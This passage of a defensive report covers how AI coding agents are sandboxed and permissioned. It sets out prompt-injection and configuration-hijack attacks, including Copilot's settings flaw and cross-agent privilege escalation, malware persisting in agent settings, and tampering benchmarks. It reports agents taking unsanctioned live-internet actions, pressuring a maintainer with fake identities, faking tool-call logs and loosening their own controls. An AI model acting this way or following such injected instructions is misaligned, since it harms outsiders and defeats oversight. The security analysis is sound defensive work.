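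The first of two agents had read-only access. It studied the request and the code, asked the user a question if necessary, and decided whether the change was within limits the researchers had set. The second agent made the change on a separate branch and had no shell, network access, MCP tools or sub-agents.

Software outside the model checked every file before the agent could write it. It blocked changes to protected parts of Mailspring, including the email sync engine and the system that made the changes. It also blocked new code that imported modules for networking or for starting other programs. The finished version then had to pass Mailspring's full test suite, and a missing test tool counted as a failure. If it passed, the system activated the new version, which the user could undo.

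| Type of request | Requests | Accepted | Fully working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular requests from users | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Requests that Mailspring's maintainers had declined | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Adversarial requests written by the researchers | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 13 accepted requests, one ran out of time and two produced features that only partly worked. The 12 activated changes took a median of seven minutes, though users had been asking for some of them for years.

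The restrictions also ruled out ten of the 23 genuine requests. Eight of these, including the three most popular requests from users, would have required changes to the synchronization engine. The five user requests that the system turned down had received 65% of the votes. The most popular was an option to stop grouping emails into conversations, which would affect more than the display because the engine archives and labels emails by conversation. The agent also couldn't add new software libraries, which left a text-formatting feature incomplete.

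Some of the overhead was avoidable. Mailspring's old code already broke the new security rules in 184 places, and agents repeatedly got stuck on violations they had not caused. The researchers solved this by having the check count only new violations. Dong and colleagues also suggest that owners study which requests the limits block, so they can widen the limits where demand is greatest.

The study is better evidence that restricted agents can do useful work than that the restrictions stop attackers. The five adversarial requests were for openly harmful actions, such as mining cryptocurrency or sending out a fake Microsoft login page. The first agent rejected all five within 24 seconds, so none tested the checks on writing. Nobody tried hiding an instruction in a request that looked legitimate. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that new code could still use Mailspring's own functions to make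 web requests and read account data. Undoing a change restores the program but can't recall an email that the changed program has sent.

### What human approval catches

The MCP standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A person may have information that the harness and the model lack, for example that a database with "test" in its name contains real customer records.

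A high approval rate doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the requests, because an automatic reviewer may approve just as many. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional reviewer for Codex, a separate agent that decides on approval requests instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user, and the reviewer refused seven of those, or about 1%.

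In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know the study was about their approvals. They refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

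Anthropic was deciding whether to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and developers may be more careful on their own machines. But the test environment would not easily explain why the testers became less careful as the prompts accumulated. People caught six commands that the classifier allowed, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

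Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve a command. In the sample prompt in Claude Code's documentation, the agent asks for permission to run the project's test suite. The prompt shows the command, which runs whatever the project's files define as tests. A stranger may have written those files, or the agent may have changed them a minute earlier. A command may also delete a folder named by a variable whose value came from an earlier command's output. Claude Code's classifier blocks forced deletions of this kind until someone specifies the exact path.

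Automatic reviewers have limits too. OpenAI's caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running outside code or stealing data, but 90.3% of those in which an agent was merely overeager. Trębacz and colleagues say that people and AI systems hired to attack it sometimes misled it into approving commands, and that they don't expect it to offer firm guarantees. (OpenAI notes that switching to this reviewer does not widen the sandbox.)

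### How prompts lead to standing permission

Trębacz and colleagues observed that frequent approval prompts lead users to approve commands they don't understand, switch off the restrictions altogether, or write rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program outside the sandbox. One user had given the agent standing permission to start a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

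The security company UpGuard (2026) examined such decisions in 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public GitHub repositories. It counted the files that let a program run without a prompt, whatever its arguments.

| Program | What it can do | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| find | Search for files, and delete them or run other programs | 29.0% |
| rm | Delete files | 22.2% |
| curl | Download and upload data | 21.3% |
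| git push | Publish code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| Python | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Node.js | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| bash | Run any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. According to UpGuard, Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions. The rule has to be broad enough to cover the next similar action, and it stays in the file until someone removes it. A user can give an agent very broad access this way over several months without deciding to.

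Developers normally keep these files out of public repositories, so the sample may over-represent careless developers. The figure for `find` is also less alarming now, because Claude Code has narrowed what such a rule covers since January.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the problem extends beyond public files. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which gives nearly the same access. These shares are higher than UpGuard's partly because Anthropic counts users, who may each have many projects, while UpGuard counts files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

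### Current defaults in Claude Code and Codex

In March 2026, Claude Code still required approval by default for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. The table compares the defaults described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation from mid to late 2026.

| Product and setting | Reading files | Editing project files | Running other commands | Using the network |
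|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans (auto mode) | Automatic | Automatic | Classifier decides | Classifier decides |
| Claude Code on Enterprise plans or with an API key (Manual mode) | Automatic | User decides | User decides | User decides |
| Codex in a folder under version control | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic inside the sandbox | User decides |
| Codex in other folders | Automatic | User decides | User decides | User decides |

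Exceptions include certain protected files, and in auto mode Claude Code asks the user the first time a file tool reads outside the project. Anthropic has announced plans to extend auto mode to Enterprise and API users.

Neither product is read-only by default in its most common setting for individual developers. Codex allows automatic edits where version control can help undo them. Version control can restore only committed work, so OpenAI advises users to work on a separate branch and commit often.

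The two defaults also fail in different ways. Codex's sandbox blocks network access for every command, but nobody reviews what a command does to files inside the project. Claude Code's classifier can recognize that a command would discard uncommitted work, but it can also wrongly allow a command. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

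Auto mode reduces some of the risk from standing permissions. While it is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command, and sends the commands those rules would have allowed to the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Users can also combine auto mode with Claude Code's sandbox, though Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

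## Running untrusted code in isolation

Unlike permission rules and approval prompts, a sandbox limits what a program can do once it is running. Sandbox designers assume the code may be hostile, rather than trying to predict what it will do, and limit the files, network addresses, processes, system calls and credentials it can reach. They also decide what to keep when the session ends.

### Processes and system calls

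A program can do little outside its own memory without the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, the program makes a system call, which the kernel carries out or refuses.

A system-call filter makes the kernel refuse certain calls from a program. Codex's built-in sandbox on Linux has used such a filter together with a kernel feature that limits which files a program can open. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, processes and network, but the programs still share the host's kernel. A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate the VM from the host. A microVM is a VM stripped down to start quickly.

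*Docker Sandboxes for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that code that gets past Codex's built-in filters has access to the host, while code that takes over the kernel of a microVM is still inside the VM and needs a further flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. Cloud companies use the same kind of boundary to keep their customers apart. Hypervisors can have flaws, so a VM makes escape harder but doesn't rule it out.

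A strong outer boundary lets a designer grant broad permissions inside it. Docker's *Security model* describes a sandbox product that gives each agent its own microVM, where the agent has full administrator rights and can install any package it needs. This is reasonable as long as the VM contains little worth stealing and has few connections to anything else.

A connection added for convenience can expose the host. Agents often need to build and start containers, and the simplest way to allow this is to connect them to the host's container engine. Docker warns that this "would give the agent full access to your environment", so its product runs a separate engine in each sandbox.

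Programs can also do harm without escaping, by using up memory, disk space or processor time. Hegelich and colleagues point out that because containers share an operating system, each one needs its own limits on these resources.

### Files

An agent usually needs some of the developer's files. Docker lets the agent work directly on the developer's project folder, on a private copy inside the VM, or with no shared folder. An agent with a private copy can read the original but can damage only the copy, and the developer can review the changes before merging them. Working on the original is more convenient, but an injected instruction could then make the agent destroy uncommitted work or alter a script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox.

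A file restriction has to apply to the location a path leads to, whatever the path's text looks like. A file in the project may be a link to a private key elsewhere on the disk. An archive may contain file names that lead outside the folder where the agent unpacks it, and a tiny archive may expand to fill the disk. The harness that Hegelich and colleagues built ignores an archive's declared size and unpacks it into a separate folder, with limits on the total unpacked size. It refuses links and moves files into the project only after checking where each would end up.

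The same harness places decoys, such as a fake private key, where a snooping program would look. If a program accesses one, the harness cancels the session's permissions without having to determine what the program was trying to do. An innocent search through every file might also trigger the cancellation.

Logs need protection as well. A harness may record file locations, past failures and even passwords, so an attacker who finds its log in the project folder can learn how the system is laid out. Hegelich and colleagues encrypt the detailed entries with a key that the agent doesn't have.

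### Outgoing connections

A strict sandbox blocks all outgoing connections except those a rule permits. In Docker's sandbox, web traffic passes through a proxy on the host, which checks each destination. Docker also applies the rules to DNS lookups and blocks ICMP messages, such as those ping sends. Even these channels can leak data, as the attack on Claude Code showed.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertised one network mode of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, as "complete isolation with no external access", but the security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that name lookups still got out. BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to correct the documentation instead. It closed the channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published the problem. Until then, a customer who trusted the original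 description might have given an agent data they would have withheld from one with an outside connection.

A permitted hostname may point to a public address when the sandbox checks it and to a machine on the company's internal network a moment later. To guard against this, Hegelich and colleagues look up the hostname once, reject internal addresses unless a rule allows them, and connect only to the address they checked.

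### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

If a developer puts access keys in the agent's environment variables, a malicious package can read them without breaking any boundary.

A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to the agent's requests on their way out, much as MiniScope does. Docker describes how this works in its product, where the proxy acts as the broker:

1. The agent prepares a request, for example to a model provider, with a placeholder instead of the key.
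2. The request leaves the VM through the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks its destination against the network rules.
4. If the rules allow the destination, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, encrypts the request again and sends it.

The proxy can read encrypted traffic because the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificates. Docker describes this as a deliberate use of the "man-in-the-middle" technique, which eavesdroppers also use.

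An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key for later use elsewhere, but can still use it through the broker while the session lasts. The broker is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it adds the key to any request that fits its rules and can't distinguish requests caused by the user from those caused by a stranger's text. It therefore also needs rules about what a request may do. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) recommends that the broker check each action against a policy before adding a short-lived credential.

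Brokers can have flaws too. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* (November 2026) describes one in Docker's product involving agent kits, which are third-party packages of agent configurations. A developer could approve a harmless kit once, and a later update could then send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Version 0.55.0 fixes the flaw. This suggests that a broker should tie each key to the addresses allowed to receive it and ask for approval again when a kit changes.

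It also matters which company holds the credentials. In November 2026 Anthropic released a self-hosted version of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Customers can use it to keep the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history on their own systems (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*). They still have to keep the credentials out of the sandbox to hide them from the code that the agent runs.

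### What survives between sessions

The safest sandbox starts empty and is deleted when the job is done, because anything a user keeps can carry an attack into the next session. Hegelich and colleagues give the examples of a script that version control runs automatically and a planted file that is trusted in later sessions. Deleting the sandbox is inconvenient for long projects, since the agent loses its installed packages, notes and unfinished work.

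A planted entry in the agent's memory can do the same, as in the attack on ChatGPT. A user can reduce these risks by keeping only a specific result, such as a list of proposed code changes, and deleting everything else. Someone still has to review that result before it runs anywhere important.

Deleting a sandbox also doesn't undo what the agent did outside it, such as sending a message or creating an online account.

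### Where to check a call

A harness can check an agent's command at several points. It can compare the command's text with a list of known dangerous patterns, or use a second model to assess whether the command looks safe. It can also wait until the command tries to open a file, start a process or connect to a server, and apply a fixed rule to that attempt. This last check is based on the actual file or address, however the command was worded, but it has little information about why the agent is requesting access.

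In November 2026, Hegelich and colleagues compared these methods on 252 cases they built. In 132 cases the call was an attack, such as an attempt to read a file outside the project, and in the other 120 it was ordinary development work, such as editing code and running tests.

| Method | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls refused | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | 0.007 ms |
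| Second model as judge | 100% | 98.3% | 142.3 ms |
| Fixed checks, as first built | 93.9% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Fixed checks, after five added rules | 100% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Model gives advice, fixed checks decide | 100% | 0% | 142.3 ms |

The judge's perfect score against attacks means very little. It refused 250 of the 252 calls, including 118 of the 120 harmless ones, so a rule that refused everything would have done almost as well. The judge was a small, four-billion-parameter model, prompted simply to block or allow each call. Hegelich and colleagues expect a leading model to refuse far less harmless work. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex refused very few requests, which suggests they are right.

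The text patterns blocked 77% of network attacks but only 18% of the attacks hidden in files and archives. A disguised program, for example, may have a harmless-looking name and appear in an ordinary command.

For the fixed checks, 93.9% is a fairer figure than the final 100%. The checks missed eight attacks, and the researchers then added rules for five of them. The other three would have done nothing because of how the harness runs commands. The 100% therefore shows only that the new rules catch the attacks that prompted them. Some of these rules recognize particular file types or key formats, so an attacker can evade them, as with text patterns, by using a format that nobody has listed.

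The experiment tested whether the harness would refuse a call, but not whether a sandbox would contain a call that the harness allowed. To avoid damage, Hegelich and colleagues gave each method a description of the call and did not run the dangerous commands. The fixed checks refused none of the 120 harmless calls, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%.

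Over 1,000 tool calls, the judge would add about two and a half minutes and the fixed checks about a thirtieth of a second. A user might accept the longer delay during a task that takes hours. But one tool call can produce thousands of system calls, and a model could not review each of those in reasonable time. A sensible design would have a model review the agent's tool calls and have fixed rules control files, processes and connections. When reviewing tool calls, the model can notice that deleting a folder goes against the user's wishes.

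### Credentials that code could reach in AgentCore

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two more flaws in AgentCore, which BeyondTrust published in September 2026. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs an agent's code in a microVM. AWS supplied a helper function that installed software packages there by inserting each package's name into a shell command. The function did not check the names properly, so a crafted name could make the microVM run other commands.

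AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the first flaw to an incomplete blocklist. AWS replaced the blocklist with a stricter rule on the format of package names, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) announced the second fix in July.

The attack never left the VM. "The sandbox held as it is designed to do," the analyst Mitch Ashley says in *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026). Running commands in the VM would have gained an attacker little on its own, because the VM exists to run untrusted code. The flaw became serious if the customer had given the Code Interpreter an AWS role, a set of permissions for other AWS services. Code inside the VM could then read the role's temporary credentials and use them wherever the role allowed.

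An attacker needed that role, a vulnerable version of AWS's software, and a way to influence the package name. Influencing the name was not hard, because it might come from a user, a document the agent had read, or a list of required packages in a stranger's repository.

In March, BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every file in the account's S3 storage and every password in its secrets store, and had full access to its DynamoDB databases. A customer could also grant access to passwords by reusing a role meant for another part of AgentCore that needed them. BeyondTrust warned that an attacker's activity might look like the application's own in AWS's logs.

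AWS told customers who couldn't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the helper. That advice is hard to apply to an agent, which normally chooses packages itself. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need AWS and a narrow role otherwise, which would do more to limit the damage from the next flaw. A broker would have kept the credentials out of the VM, but an attacker could still have used a broad role through the broker, so the role would need to be narrow anyway.

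### Nineteen actions on the live internet

An agent can also harm people outside its sandbox without breaking out of it. *Incident Report* (2026) describes such a case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that published it and that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times in virtual machines, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools.

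In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. One intended victim, a member of the public, was suspicious of the code and opened it in a sandbox, which protected them. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

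None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. The isolation protected AISI, but the agents could still harm others through the open internet connection. Withholding credentials would not have been enough to prevent this, because an agent with internet access can create its own accounts. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them even though they started in fresh virtual machines.

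These runs are a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters, and in some runs it had misconfigured the task so that the agent wrongly concluded it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI can't be sure when they understood that they were dealing with real people. But the faulty task doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

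The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, and AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that most evaluations resumed around the start of October, after AISI added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring of tests.

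Those controls have to be detailed. An agent may need to download a tool from GitHub, but a rule that permits all traffic to GitHub also lets the agent propose malicious code there. The sandbox would have to distinguish downloading from posting, for example by inspecting requests at the proxy.

Bhushan calls the AISI case an "authority failure" because the agents used access they already had for things nobody had authorized. In OpenAI's evaluation incident of July 2026, by contrast, the models got past the isolation. A stronger sandbox would help in OpenAI's case but would have made no difference at AISI, which had opened the connection deliberately.

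### Whether isolation is enough

AI Now, a research institute that studies AI's effects on society, doubts that any of the usual defences are sufficient. Its researchers had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check third-party code for security problems, a job that vendors often advertise. Instructions hidden in the code led the agent to run an attacker's commands. Like the NCSC, AI Now traces the problem to how language models work, and it doesn't expect developers to fix it in the model.

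It therefore advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, including the host machine, its configuration files and remote services. It gives the same advice if the agent's output informs a security decision or feeds an automated process that doesn't sanitize it. The advice applies even when a human must approve the agent's actions, because people tire of approval prompts.

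The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* accepts much of the diagnosis but recommends layers of defence. Fixed limits outside the model restrict files, tools and outgoing connections. Classifiers, checks in the harness and human confirmation then catch some of what those limits allow. For riskier uses, the Forum also suggests forbidding agents to combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. It acknowledges that such limits make agents less useful.

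Much of the disagreement depends on what arbitrary code can access. Taken literally, AI Now's rule would forbid an agent to run a stranger's tests in a disposable virtual machine with no credentials and no network. Code there could do little except damage the machine and corrupt its own results. AI Now's experiment showed commands running on a host machine, so it isn't evidence against this arrangement. The rule would also exclude most coding agents, since they routinely read outside material and run programs.

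However, few people use agents in such a bare environment. Developers want the agent to edit their real project, download packages and log in to services, and each of these reopens a channel the sandbox had closed. The Forum's members also sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to find the remaining risk acceptable.

Isolation does not address AI Now's concern about output. Suppose a company has an agent examine a new library in a sealed virtual machine, and hidden text in the library leads the agent to report that the library is safe. Nothing has escaped the virtual machine, but the company then installs the library on its own servers. If the company has no other way to check the library, it would be wise to follow AI Now's advice not to rely on the agent's report when deciding whether to install it.

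## Agents that can change their own settings and permissions

Sandboxes and permission rules depend on settings, which most agents read from ordinary files. An agent with only a text-editing tool may therefore be able to give itself any permission the harness can grant, if it can write to the right file. That file might hold the rules the harness checks before each call, a list of commands to run at startup, or the standing instructions the model reads before every task.

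Hooks make it especially easy to exploit access to an agent's configuration. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) points out that an attacker who can change the configuration can add a hook that runs any shell command before or after a tool call. The harness runs the hook, so the model cannot refuse. The hook also survives a restart, whereas an injected instruction normally disappears when the conversation ends.

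### The GitHub Copilot flaw of 2025

In June 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw (CVE-2025-53773) in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works inside Microsoft's VS Code editor. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without asking the user. It also saved its edits to disk without showing them to the user for review.

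VS Code keeps a project's settings in the same folder. One experimental setting, available in the standard version of the editor, turned off all of Copilot's confirmation prompts. An attack took four steps:

1. Copilot reads a source file, web page or GitHub issue that contains a hidden instruction.
2. It follows the instruction and adds the setting to the project's settings file, creating the file if necessary.
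3. The setting takes effect at once.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command without a prompt.

Rehberger demonstrated this on Windows and macOS. He also made a version with invisible instructions, which worked several times but was unreliable, partly because models often refused to follow them.

Every check in this attack worked as designed. Copilot was allowed to edit project files, and it was supposed to skip the prompts when the settings disabled them. The mistake was treating the settings file like any other project file. The attack on Amp, another coding agent, had the same cause.

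Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. By then Rehberger had found other files that Copilot could use in a similar way, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run. He recommends that a person approve every edit before it is saved. This would help, but a reviewer could easily miss one changed setting among hundreds of lines of new code.

### Two agents that edit each other's settings

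Many developers use several agents on the same project. In September 2025, Rehberger described an attack on such setups that he called "cross-agent privilege escalation". Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, comments that sensible agents could no longer change their own settings by then, but that this protection fails if another agent can change them.

Suppose Copilot can't edit its own settings but can edit Claude Code's, which are in the same project folder. An injected instruction leads Copilot to add a permission rule or a tool server for Claude Code. Claude Code has more access the next time the developer starts it, and can use that access to loosen Copilot's settings. Claude Code's trust dialog would probably not prevent this, because a developer who already works in the folder has usually accepted it. Rehberger considered such attacks "very possible today" with the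 defaults of the time, which vendors may have tightened since.

Both attacks break the same rule: the files that any agent can write must not overlap with the files that control any agent. Let *W*ᵢ be the set of files that agent *i* can write, and *C*ⱼ the set of files that control agent *j*. The rule requires

*W*ᵢ ∩ *C*ⱼ = ∅ for every *i* and *j*

With three agents, there are nine combinations of an agent and the settings it could change. Preventing each agent from changing its own settings covers only three of them. A vendor can do this for its own product, but it doesn't know which other agents a developer will install, so the developer or an administrator has to prevent agents from changing each other's settings.

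Both sets are larger than they may seem. *W* includes everything the agent can write to through shell commands and scripts, as well as through its editing tool. If a settings file makes the harness run a script, *C* includes both the script and the settings file. *C* also includes any file that determines who may write to the others, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara.

Some features make the rule impossible to follow. The coding agent Aider has an optional mode in which it watches every file in a project for specially marked comments. According to *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Aider treats some of these comments as background instructions and others as if the user had typed them. In this mode, every source file can control Aider. Another coding agent working in the same folder would need to write to those files to do its job. The developer would have to turn the mode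 off or give each agent its own copy of the project.

### Mini Shai-Hulud: malware in agent settings

Attackers have already used agent settings to keep malware running. Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, or self-copying program, that spreads through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project within six minutes, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). The worm then spread to other publishers' packages. The security training institute SANS reports a larger wave on May 19, with 639 malicious versions of 323 packages.

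When a developer installed one of these packages, the malware stole credentials and wrote startup entries into the settings of Claude Code and VS Code. The malware then ran again when someone used Claude Code in the project or opened the folder in VS Code. Snyk warned that uninstalling the package did not remove these entries. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds that, in the later wave, the malware searched the disk for other projects and copied the entries into them.

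An ordinary installation script wrote the entries with the developer's own access, and the harness later ran them like any other hook, so the attackers did not need to mislead a model. The no-overlap rule therefore has to cover every program that untrusted code can start, even if no agent is involved. Installing the package in a sandbox without write access to these settings would have prevented the malware from persisting this way.

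Later variants spread the entries more widely. In August 2026 Microsoft described a variant, found in more than 400 packages, that could use stolen GitHub credentials to add Claude and VS Code settings to shared repositories. Downloading and opening the project could then infect a colleague who had never installed the package. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that the related Miasma worm used seven configuration files across four coding tools and three package managers.

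Matsuoka uses a simple model to show how agents that infect each other can sustain an outbreak. Suppose that an infected agent with broad network access infects, on average, 0.75 others of its kind and 0.40 more isolated agents before someone removes it. An infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because each case leads to less than one new case. But the isolated agents also pass it back. If we include the cases that travel through them, one infected networked agent leads on average to

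0.75 + (0.40 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.45) = 1.15

new infections among networked agents, so the outbreak grows. With the lower rates Matsuoka assumes for a system with message isolation, unchangeable settings and faster removal, the figure is about 0.36. These rates are invented for illustration, but they show why testing each kind of agent separately can miss a danger that arises when they share files or messages.

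### OpenClaw's unsandboxed default

OpenClaw is especially exposed to this kind of tampering. Matsuoka notes that its sandbox is off by default, according to its documentation, and that its shell tool can create, edit or delete files wherever the host permits. In an ordinary personal installation, the user's account probably also owns OpenClaw's settings and program code. If so, the agent can rewrite the software that checks its calls, and an injected instruction could lead it to remove any rule in that software that restricts it. Turning on the sandbox and keeping OpenClaw's own files outside it would prevent the shell from changing them.

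Plugins create a similar problem without changing any existing code. They run inside OpenClaw's gateway, the program that manages its tools, memory and settings, so they have the same access as the gateway. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested malicious plugins on OpenClaw and a related system, NemoClaw. The attacks succeeded every time with all five models tested, because a plugin's code runs without going through the model.

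The same benchmark has 60 tasks that tamper with an agent's memory or configuration. In some, the user asks the agent to process a document or email containing an instruction to save something to memory. In others, a malicious skill writes to the memory directly, or the attack changes the gateway's settings. The test then restarts the gateway and checks whether the planted content is still there and influences a new, harmless conversation. Niu and colleagues ran the tasks on OpenClaw, on NemoClaw, which separates the gateway from the program that runs tools, and on SeClaw, a variant with many more defences.

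| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| Average | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |

The figures are the share of tampering attacks that succeeded. The two GPT models did considerably better on SeClaw than on OpenClaw, but the other three did worse. Successful attacks on Opus rose from 6 to 19 out of 60. Niu and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's worse result to SeClaw's more structured tools, which led the model to fill required fields with real credentials that it had withheld on OpenClaw.

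SeClaw checks the agent's memory for tampering and can restore an earlier snapshot, but together these features reduced the success of memory attacks by only about one percentage point. Nearly all of SeClaw's average improvement must therefore have come from resisting configuration attacks. SeClaw has fewer settings to change, which made six of the ten configuration attacks impossible. Removing dangerous settings worked much better than looking for tampering afterwards, though it also made the system less flexible.

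All five models have newer successors, which may resist more of these attacks, but the malicious plugins would work just as well with a better model.

### Gradual weakening

An agent can also weaken its controls gradually. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a loosened test, a new write permission and a removed approval. Each change could have an innocent explanation. The test may have been too strict, the tool may have needed to save its results, and the approval prompt may have interrupted the work too often. A reviewer who sees the changes weeks apart might accept all three. It would help to show the reviewer both the latest edit and the total change since the last full review of the configuration.

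Gertler and colleagues call this pattern "progressive envelope degradation" and propose a standard record to make it visible. The developer would record the harness's configuration at release and which parts may change. For each run, the record would show the configuration at the start and end, and every material change in between. A change counts as material if it alters the model, any part of the harness (such as its tools, permissions, tests or memory), or the ability to keep and reverse changes. Each entry would give the old and new values, who or what requested the change, who authorized it, how long it applied and whether anyone reversed it. Claude Code doesn't produce such a record, but its logs and file histories allow a partial reconstruction.

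An agent that can turn off an approval might also be able to leave the change out of the record, so the record must be stored where the agent can't alter earlier entries. Even a protected record can be incomplete or false. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation incident, which found that agents had shared ways to fake tool calls so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such fakes, all small in scale. Agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigation did not establish that any had succeeded.

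Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend recording each change at the point where it takes effect and regularly comparing the record with the current configuration. Software that the agent can't change has to make this comparison. The record can reveal a weakened control, but it doesn't prevent the agent from using its new access before anyone notices.

### Keeping control files out of reach

Prevention is more reliable if a separate process holds the rules, under an account whose files the agent can't write. The agent then has to ask that process to make any change. Separation does little if the process accepts whatever the agent requests. NemoClaw separates its gateway from the program that runs tools, yet it did only slightly better than OpenClaw. If the gateway saves a poisoned memory because the agent asks it to, it becomes a confused deputy. The process that holds the rules should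 either refuse requests that expand the agent's access or refer them to someone with the authority to approve them.

When control files have to stay in the project folder, the operating system or a sandbox can make them read-only for the agent and every program it starts. This protection must also cover files that don't exist yet, since the attack on Copilot could create a missing settings file. A list of protected files is hard to keep complete, because any new editor or agent may run commands from a file that isn't on the list. It is safer to let the agent write only to certain folders and keep control files elsewhere. However, some control files also have other uses. A coding agent often has good reason to edit the file that lists a JavaScript project's required packages, but that file can also contain commands that run during installation. The harness could allow changes to the package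 list, require approval for changes to the commands, and let the agent install new packages only in a sandbox.

Tools and skills need protection against later changes too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the practice of approving a skill once and trusting it from then on. In December 2025, researchers exploited this practice to run real ransomware through a skill. Once approved, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

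A harness can instead tie each approval to an exact version. It calculates a fingerprint of the approved files, a short code that will almost certainly change if the files do. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the harness asks for approval again. This would catch changes to a tool on the user's machine, but not to one that runs on its supplier's server. It would also miss new code that an unchanged skill downloads when it runs. Skills that download code therefore need a sandbox with restricted network access, even after approval.

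A harness might avoid constant prompts by automatically accepting updates that come with proof of their origin, but that proof doesn't show that the code is safe. Snyk explains that the malicious TanStack packages carried valid certificates because the attackers had hijacked the project's own build system. The certificates correctly showed where the packages came from. An automatic update could be reasonable if the new version has no more access than the old one and runs in the same sandbox.

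### Restoring a known state

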